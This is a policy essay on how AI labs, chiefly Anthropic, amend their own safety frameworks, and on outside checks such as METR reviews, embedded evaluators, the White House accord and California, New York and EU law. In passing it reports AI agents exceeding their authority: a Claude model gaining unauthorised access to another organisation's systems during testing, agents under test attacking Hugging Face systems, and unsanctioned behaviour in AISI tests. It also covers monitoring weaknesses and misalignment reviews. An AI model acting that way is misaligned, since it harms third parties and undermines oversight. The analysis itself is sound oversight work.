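A lab can change a safety framework that it wrote itself. At Anthropic, management proposes changes and only the board has to approve them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish each new version no later than the day it takes effect and to record what has changed. The public can see every amendment, but the company can start relying on it before anyone outside has time to object.

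Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period.

| Version | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Promise to pause if safety work fell behind; fixed tests and deadlines | Less, in every respect |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Testers choose their own methods but must argue that a model is far enough from danger | More over methods, less over unclear results |
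| 2.1, March 2025 | New thresholds; no duty to write the next level's tests early | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | More |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Promise to pause withdrawn; Risk Reports and public goals added | Much more over releases, less over what it keeps private |
| 3.1, early April 2026 | Automated-research threshold reworded; statement that Anthropic may still pause | About the same |
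| 3.2, late April 2026 | The trust may demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Less |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons reworded | Mixed |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Automated-research threshold narrowed; fewer staff receive the full Risk Report | More |

### Looser tests and fewer insiders

The October 2024 revision is best known for relaxing testing rules, including the three-month deadline that Anthropic had just missed. It also downgraded the threshold for a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. Under version 1.0, that ability would have triggered the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. Since version 2.0, it has only prompted more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic had concluded that the ability did not require ASL-3 at the level first described. The board also stopped approving the tests in advance.

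Version 2.0 loosened the rules about method but placed the burden of proof on Anthropic. Under version 1.0, a model passed if it stayed below set scores on tests chosen beforehand. Version 2.0 required a positive argument that the model was far enough from the threshold. This stricter requirement turned out to matter more than the looser rules. Seven months later, Anthropic could not make that argument for Claude Opus 4 and had to activate ASL-3.

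In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to write the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. It said that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is reasonable, but a company that writes a rule years ahead has the advantage of not yet knowing which answer will be convenient. Anthropic gave up that advantage less than two months before it reached ASL-3.

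The change of 14 May 2025 is harder to defend. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to prevent theft of the model weights. Before the change, the only insiders it explicitly did not require protection against were highly sophisticated ones controlled by a state. Version 2.2 extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic activated ASL-3 eight days later.

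Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. It added that few employees would be able to steal the weights. Both statements may be true, but a single employee who copied the weights could put them online, and then any number of people could use the model without its filters. Anthropic may have been right that the remaining risk was small. But when it wrote the standard, it already knew roughly how many employees could steal the weights, so it could have made this argument in October instead of in the week before a launch.

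### What Anthropic withdrew in February 2026

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic presented its policy as a promise to stop when it could not make a model safe enough. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". The promise did not depend on what competitors did, except under an escape clause in a footnote.

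Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that language with the company's own plans, its recommendations for the whole industry, and duties to delay that apply only if Anthropic has a clear lead or its rivals are equally careful. Protection against theft by states, which the old policy had reserved for a future safety level, became a recommendation.

Anthropic also gave up a duty that was much closer to taking effect. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Williams and Freund explain that once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic was already struggling to rule out that its models had crossed this threshold when Version 3.0 dropped it and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI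 progress into one.

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors did. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, the channel for anonymous complaints and the yearly check on whether it had followed its procedures.

The main additions were the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Risk Reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and in them the company must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Version 3.0 also introduced outside review, but required it only when a report covered a "highly capable" model and Anthropic had redacted the public version so heavily that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. No model met that description at the time, though Anthropic was already running trial reviews.

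### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic compared the policy's record with its hopes from 2023. It thought the policy had led its staff to build better safeguards, because teams treated them as a condition of launching. Other labs had copied the idea, and several governments had begun to require published frameworks.

Anthropic had also expected to have clear evidence to show governments and competitors when a model crossed a threshold. The evidence was ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time a long study finished. Anthropic had expected governments to be ready to help by the time safeguards became too hard for one company, but the US government had instead turned toward competitiveness and growth.

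Anthropic therefore faced future requirements that it did not believe it could meet alone. It cited, for example, RAND's conclusion that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy. It preferred to change the policy openly before reaching those levels.

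The collective-action argument also played a large part, as did Karnofsky's concern that burdensome thresholds put pressure on the company's judgment. He has also said that he always regarded the first policy as a trial, and that nobody should expect a new kind of risk management to need changes only in its details.

These reasons explain why Anthropic needed a different policy, but they don't all support the one it chose. If the evidence at a threshold is ambiguous, the company could ask outsiders to judge it. If security against the most capable states is impossible, it could drop that requirement and still promise to pause over dangers it can control, such as a model that fails its alignment tests. Only the collective-action argument counts against promises to pause in general, and it is weakest for short delays.

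### The charge of a broken promise

Critics object more to how Anthropic and its staff used the old policy than to the new policy itself. One critic recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the old policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. They said this in response to complaints that Anthropic was advancing the frontier after giving the impression that it would not. According to this critic, people took jobs at the company, trusted it, or supported its approach to regulation partly because it had bound itself to stop.

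The timing makes the accusation more serious. For more than two years the promise constrained Anthropic little, because its models were not dangerous enough to require a long pause. Anthropic withdrew the promise when its leaders, by Karnofsky's own account, saw a reasonable chance that it would soon require one. In its announcement, Anthropic presents the timing as a virtue, since it made the change before breaking the promise. A critic would say that Anthropic benefited from the promise while it was easy to keep and withdrew it before having to make a sacrifice for it.

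Some critics add that the policy never bound Anthropic, because the company could rewrite its commitment to pause whenever pausing looked like a bad idea. They think Anthropic should have presented the policy as a statement of its current intentions.

Karnofsky replies that his writing had always presented these commitments as a route to regulation, and had discussed escape clauses for when rivals would not cooperate. The record supports him, and the critic who remembers the talk of masts accepts that he was consistent. But his consistency doesn't answer a complaint about what other employees said. Karnofsky has also asked for specifics about who promised what to whom, and says he has seen few. That is a fair request, although private conversations rarely leave a record, and the company's published text was specific enough to answer it.

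Another reply is that the strategy always depended on governments turning voluntary policies into law, so a policy built around informing the public made more sense as strong regulation became less likely. Critics answer that political will is partly the company's responsibility. They argue that if competition was forcing Anthropic to abandon a measure it considered important for human survival, it should have said so as loudly as it could and campaigned for a pause that bound everyone.

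Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, so his household gains a great deal if the company keeps growing. This is a good reason to give more weight to assessments by people with no stake in the company. It doesn't refute his arguments, and he discloses facts that are awkward for Anthropic.

Williams and Freund, the two GovAI researchers, disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which would put it behind its competitors. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They preferred the third option because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than retain a commitment it would not follow.

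They also criticize Anthropic for letting people believe that the promise was binding and not correcting them. They note that the new reports and goals still depend mostly on the company assessing itself, and that other labs, which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, may now weaken them without offering any new transparency. They think whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how its rivals react.

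Their three options leave out a smaller promise that Anthropic could have kept. It could have committed to a delay of, say, three months for any model that failed certain tests, whatever its competitors did. This would have preserved some of the trust the old promise had earned.

Anthropic's conduct since then offers evidence for both sides. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that its safety work could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei called the six-week delay to the company's next training run "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had dropped its promise purely for money, it probably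 would not have paused releases or delayed training.

But Amodei describes these as voluntary steps that he hopes to formalise over time, and he still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Because no rule required the pause, Anthropic can end it without an amendment, a board vote or an explanation.

### Rewording the thresholds

A lab can also gain freedom by changing when a duty begins. Anthropic has rewritten its automated-research threshold three times since the start of 2026. In February it replaced the two older levels with a single test based on the pace of progress between 2018 and 2024. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) introduced the two ways to reach the threshold that still apply: full replacement of its researchers or a doubling of the pace of progress. That version measured the doubling against the progress Anthropic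 would expect without significant help from AI.

In July Anthropic added a second comparison. Progress must now also be double the fastest rate the company sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. Suppose models used to improve by 10 points a year on some scale. New ideas have become harder to find, so without AI they would now improve by only 7 points. With AI's help they improve by 15, which is more than double 7 but less than double 10.

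April wording: 2 × 7 = 14, so 15 points is enough

July wording: 2 × 7 = 14 and 2 × 10 = 20, so 15 points is not enough

The July version also requires that the trend "seems likely" to lead to further acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it "could". Both edits make the threshold harder to reach.

Anthropic had a sensible reason for the change. The threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and AI that only offsets a slowdown may never lead to that. But a lab that depends on AI for half its progress has other problems, even if its total pace looks ordinary. Its models do much of the work on their successors, which gives them more opportunities to sabotage it, and its staff may understand less of what they are building. The April wording would have covered some of these cases.

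The timing was also poor, because version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, one week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report. That report covered the models METR thought might already be over the threshold.

Despite the narrower wording, Anthropic still had to declare the threshold met four months later. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic could also have waited for a model that clearly met the threshold before declaring it met. The July change therefore looks more like an honest attempt to define something difficult than a way to avoid the threshold, although it probably delayed the announcement.

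In May Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons, lowering the bar for harm but raising the bar for what the model can do. In February the threshold covered models that significantly helped a team of experts to cause damage "far beyond" COVID-19. Now a weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 is enough, but the model must be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist, which is much more than giving significant help. The new wording took effect two weeks before Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale.

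Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with each recent version, which is worth checking because the summaries can leave things out. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each Risk Report. Version 3.4 only requires Anthropic to solicit internal feedback, which could come from people who worked on the report. In the changelog, Anthropic mentions a change to "how we use internal feedback" and describes that revision as mostly clarification.

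### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework on 15 April 2025, one day before it released o3, the first model it assessed under the new rules. The company cut its risk levels from four to two and stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk, handling it instead through usage rules and other policies. It openly listed these changes and a clause that lets it weaken safeguards if a rival does without them.

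Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, found a change missing from the list. The 2023 framework had called for safety tests on fine-tuned versions of a model, which are copies given extra training on a particular subject. The 2025 version requires these tests only if OpenAI is going to publish the model's weights. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the ordinary model does not show, so the tests help find the worst that a model could do. Adler accepted that people could disagree about whether the tests were necessary, but he objected that OpenAI had dropped the commitment without telling anyone.

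OpenAI plans to replace this version too. Its disputed reading of the rule on misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex has shown that a company can also loosen a rule by reinterpreting it. This can give the company as much freedom as a new version would, without the change being recorded in a changelog.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety-case reviews, which already applied to general releases, to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. This is useful because a model that speeds up research can be dangerous before any customer sees it. The company also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list of risks. Google DeepMind still decides for itself whether a safety case is good enough, but these changes show that a company can make its framework stricter under competition.

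### How to judge an amendment

Readers can assess a change to any lab's framework with five checks:

1. Compare the date with the lab's launches, including the first internal use of a new model. A rule that changes a few days before a model would have had to meet it deserves suspicion.
2. Find out who approved the change and whether anyone without a financial stake could have refused. Advice does not count as approval.
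3. Look for a case that the old text would have stopped and the new text allows. If there is one, the duty is weaker, even if the lab calls the change a clarification. If the two texts give the same answer in every case you can think of, it is only clearer.
4. Ask whether the lab could have foreseen its reason when it made the promise. New evidence is a much better excuse than a cost that was always going to arrive.
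5. List what the lab offered in return, and check later whether it delivered.

Anthropic's exclusion of insiders from its security standard in May 2025 was a poor amendment. Anthropic made the change eight days before it had to meet the standard. The board approved it, and the trust could only advise. The new standard clearly no longer covers an employee with privileged access who copies the weights, as the old one did. Anthropic justified the change with facts about its own staff that it already had, and its changelog lists no compensating change. In its favour, Anthropic disclosed the change and its reasoning, and the practical risk may have been small. But a framework would become worthless if a company amended it this way at every launch.

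The withdrawal of the promise to pause is a much larger change with a more mixed result. Anthropic may now go ahead with a model whose risks it cannot reduce to an acceptable level, whereas the old text required it to wait unless the escape clause applied. The same board approved the change under the same procedure. The change took effect on the day Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally, so the company's most powerful model so far never had to meet the old rules. The timing may be a coincidence, since a rewrite of this size takes months.

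Anthropic could have foreseen most of its reasons for changing the framework. Its 2023 policy had a clause about reckless competitors, and the company knew that its higher safety levels might be impossible for a single firm to meet. It had less reason to expect that the tests would be so ambiguous, or that the US government would lose interest in safety so completely.

The rewrite also offered a good deal in return, some of which has proved valuable. Anthropic has published Risk Reports, met one roadmap goal early and announced that it had crossed its most important threshold. The quality has been uneven. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In April the trust gained the power to demand an outside review, but according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic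 Risk Report*, it had not used that power for the August report. The rewrite gave the public more information but removed the only rule that could have forced the company to stop regardless of its competitors, which is a bad exchange for a reader who wants to know whether Anthropic will hold back a dangerous model.

Labs could make their amendments easier to trust without giving up much. A company could announce any weakening of its framework 60 days before it takes effect, and apply the old rule to every model already in training or testing. It could still correct a bad rule, but it could no longer weaken one to release a particular model. An exception for emergencies would be reasonable if someone outside management had to approve it.

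Anthropic's next amendment may test this. In its prospectus, the company admits that it has previously failed to notice a large acceleration in its research at the time. It does not intend to let Claude design new frontier models by itself without effective human oversight, and is considering a policy change to keep that work under human control, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from a Chinese technology site. A new rule would be a real restriction if it named decisions that a person must make and applied regardless of what OpenAI and Google were doing. If it only required "meaningful" human involvement, Anthropic could probably comply without changing anything.

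## Checks from outside the company

A lab can write, apply and amend its own rules, so the public needs somebody outside the company to check whether it follows them. Outside reviewers can see much of a lab's evidence but can't stop a release. Governments and courts can punish a lab or take a model off the market, but they usually know far less about the model than the reviewers do.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

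METR, the testing nonprofit that helped develop if-then commitments, has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Donors fund METR, which has not accepted money from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of frontier labs, although the labs give it free access to their models. In August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months, an amount Anthropic earns in about nine hours at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic chooses its reviewers, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them and can itself demand a review.

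*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that misaligned models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of the August report, so they depended on Anthropic's account of its tests and monitoring. They called their review "relatively lightweight".

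Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they believed this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That conclusion may not hold for long as models become more capable. Anthropic released stronger models in September and again in November, and each one needs a new assessment.

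The researchers criticized the argument much more than the conclusion. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had also left out of the public version some examples that made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have redacted any part of this review or vetoed its publication, but it did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after hearing its comments. The company deserves some credit for letting an unflattering review appear. Still, reviewers who know that the company can block publication may soften their criticism without being asked.

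METR had much better access for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which it published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic gave it a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other data about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. It did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

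Some evidence has to be redacted because a recipe for faster AI research would be dangerous to publish. But the public then has to trust METR's judgment, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second reviewer with the same access would help, since readers could at least see whether two independent teams interpreted the evidence the same way.

Access also let METR notice a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Anthropic wrote publicly in August that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated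 an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was accurate as a best guess, but it hid how close the company was to its own threshold. Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Nobody outside the company can tell whether METR influenced that decision, but the assessment would at least have made it harder for Anthropic to keep describing the question as settled.

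No rule required Anthropic to act on either assessment. The best example of a critical finding that had consequences is from May, when METR judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR published its original review together with an updated one that took into account the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. The criticism led to a better report but did not oblige Anthropic to restrict the models the report covered.

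Outside work has also improved Anthropic's security directly. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its own search had missed. These led it to a fourth case of a Claude model gaining unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no other case as serious.

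In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The four competitors accepted similar examinations at the same time, so a lab can't easily argue that outside review would put it at a disadvantage.

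A company can drop an outside checker that it chose to invite. The UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent in its tests of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic later reportedly left the institute out of testing Mythos 5.1. The reason may be innocent, such as a lack of time, but people would not have to wonder about it if the company could not drop the checker.

### Embedded evaluators since September

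An embedded evaluator works inside a lab with access like an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring in such evaluators, and Amodei (2026) described their role in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Assessing training matters because a lab can make dangerous mistakes months before it has anything to release.

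On 18 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that the company had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and was in early talks with several organisations, including Hugging Face.

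Six METR employees now have company equipment, desks, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic can't veto them, which is a clear improvement on the terms of the October review. Anthropic can still require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, and it decides whether a given fact belongs in one of them. An independent arbitrator could settle disputes over those decisions without exposing any secrets, and appointing one would cost Anthropic very little.

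Financial independence is harder to arrange. Anthropic writes that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR largely meets this standard, although it gets free use of models. Accenture's independence is more doubtful. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Since December 2025, the two have also had a partnership to bring Claude to Accenture's business clients. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion, so it would survive without Anthropic, but the managers who sell Claude would not welcome a report from their colleagues that it was dangerous.

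Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be an effective check on the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that hosts some lab employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take back any authority it grants METR.

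The evidence so far counts against the first objection, at least in its strongest form. METR has said publicly that one of Anthropic's reports did not support its conclusion and that another was far from adequate. A captured reviewer would have been less critical. But personal ties might matter more when a finding could cost Anthropic billions of dollars, which these findings did not. Gyges is right about the other two points. Six people can't follow everything in a company that had to search 481 million transcripts for one kind of incident, and no law prevents Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

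Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners are public officials with legal powers. A bank can't choose or dismiss them, and their agencies can order it to change its practices. Examiners keep most of their findings confidential, so METR can tell the public more than a bank examiner would. Some banks pay fees toward their own supervision, which suggests that it is acceptable for a lab to fund its evaluators as long as it can't decide who receives the money.

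Good access also doesn't guarantee a good test. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that evaluators' results are hard to compare because their methods are inconsistent, and that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights. She added that testers who examine only the model can miss the effect of the software around it, which can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. EconoTimes reports that checking the complete system is still expensive.

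Adding evaluators also gives more people access to valuable secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed the nonprofit's publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator who reads a lab's research plans needs security close to the lab's own, which a small nonprofit will struggle to afford.

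Some of these gaps may soon narrow. Anthropic has given itself until 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. It acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it. The proposal will be most useful if it lets someone other than the lab appoint the evaluators and decide when they leave.

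### The White House accord

Two weeks before METR's team moved in, six companies made a similar promise at the White House. On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies should set up:

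1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

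The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and acknowledged that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

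The companies pay for all four layers and choose the auditor. The published terms, as Mascellino describes them, set no level of danger at which a company must stop and don't require the auditor to publish anything. The first two layers cover work the leading labs already claim to do.

The third and fourth could change more. OpenAI already has a board committee that can halt a release, and Anthropic has one that helps oversee safety. Meta and xAI would need committees independent of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who control the votes that elect the companies' directors. Anyone can check in a year whether those two companies have named such a committee and an outside auditor. Only twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a framework by the end of 2025, which suggests that some signatories will fall short.

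### What Amodei proposes and what he makes conditional

In his September essay, Amodei goes further than the accord by arguing that labs should improve their models more slowly. One reason he gives is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, in which AI agents under test at OpenAI attacked systems they hadn't been asked to attack. He expects that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

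Amodei argues that a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI by studying them. Current models show many of the faults that worry people, so researchers could now use an extra year or two to study those faults. This is a good argument for slowing down now. It also implies that the extra time is valuable even if only one careful lab takes it, provided the lab publishes what it learns.

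His plan has three steps, and Anthropic has committed itself to only the first:

| Step | Who has to act | What Anthropic does alone |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators in every frontier lab | Each company, and governments that require it | Has begun with METR, Accenture and SecureBio |
| Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government support | A 14-day wait before using new frontier models for research on their successors, and one delayed training run |
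| An agreement that includes authoritarian states | The United States and other governments | Nothing comparable |

Some of these conditions are justified. Competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law, which is meant to stop companies from limiting supply together. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government help. A single company also can't negotiate with China. But antitrust law does not prevent one lab from setting a longer wait for itself, so it can't be the reason Anthropic chose 14 days when it wants legislation to require 60 to 90.

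Amodei also writes that coordinated pacing would let labs do this work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the plan much easier for a commercial lab to support, since no lab would lose customers if they all slowed down together. Support for the plan is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would give up by itself.

In November, Amodei added five principles for legislation. He wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. He also wants it to set speed limits that prevent AI from improving itself without restraint, and to pace the development of the most advanced models. He describes Anthropic's measures as first steps toward following these principles voluntarily.

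The prospectus, which is written to sell shares, is less committal. It warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report that Basu cites, while laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The founders' letter about keeping the option to slow down warns investors that Anthropic might do so but does not promise that it will.

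Critics see a wider gap between the essays and the company's conduct. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces nine examples listed by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. They include heavy spending on faster AI research, the withdrawn promise to pause, and a letter to Congress that blamed incidents of hacking by Claude on a faulty test setup. Calvin also objected to Anthropic's comment after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place". That comment is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that a lab behind the leader still has influence.

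The most serious item is a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which later leaked. Mowshowitz considered it stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and said it would have replaced so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. Calvin thought it set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a company's models. A lab that wants limits on the pace of AI development should make them easy for a regulator to apply.

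In a long reply, Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better. He considered the research spending ordinary business that had begun before his essay, and defended the change to the safety framework as necessary flexibility. He also listed choices in which Anthropic accepted a disadvantage for the sake of safety, such as strict biological safeguards, the delay to Mythos and support for California's SB 53, which Anthropic had wanted to be stronger. The list is substantial, and few competitors could match it. But the examples that worry Calvin most concern whether anyone else will be able to restrain Anthropic, and good voluntary choices do not show that anyone will.

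Much of the plan depends on OpenAI, whose position is mixed. It signed the accord and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over safety, and 394 of its employees have asked for an industry slowdown. But on the day of the accord, Basu reports, it launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. Withholding one model is also quite different from accepting a limit on the pace of all its models. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has also stopped supporting export controls, which Amodei wants the United States to maintain while it negotiates with China.

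### When the law makes a lab keep its own rules

California, New York and the European Union have each made part of the voluntary system legally binding. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. The EU's AI Act applies to any provider of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk", and a code of practice sets out how companies can comply.

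| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same | Assess and reduce systemic risks; under the code, keep a framework and report on each model |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
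| Enforcement | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer sets its thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, protects its weights and manages the dangers of using models internally. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

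The law therefore binds a lab to its own rules, but only until the lab rewrites them. A company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. Suppose a framework bars any model that lies in more than half of a set of tests, and a new coding model exceeds that limit. The company could add an exception for coding models before the release, publish it within 30 days and still comply. It would risk a penalty if it released the model first and explained the exception afterwards, as xAI did in 2025.

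Labs also choose which document the law applies to. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Calvin calls the compliance document weaker and objects that it has no binding provisions on internal use of models. Amodei defends the arrangement because it gives the company flexibility. But it leaves the public less protected, because California would have a much weaker case under SB 53 if Anthropic broke a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, such as the trust's right to approve certain Risk Reports.

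In the best-known alleged breach, the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without misalignment safeguards. OpenAI denied this, citing its narrower reading of the Preparedness Framework. No court has publicly settled the question. The case shows how vague wording helps a lab once its framework has legal force. A violation is hard to establish when the lab can dispute what the framework requires.

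SB 53 also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not protect every conversation with an outside expert or a journalist. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October say they were following the company's rules for working with outside experts, so a dispute like theirs could easily fall outside the law's protection.

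New York's legislature passed a stricter bill that would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that removed that ban and brought the law much closer to California's. The new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may still be important, because its staff can build knowledge of each lab and will publish annual reports.

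The European system is the strongest of the three. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the code agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and in many cases to use independent outside evaluators. If they change their frameworks, they must give the AI Office the new version and their reasons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the AI Act.

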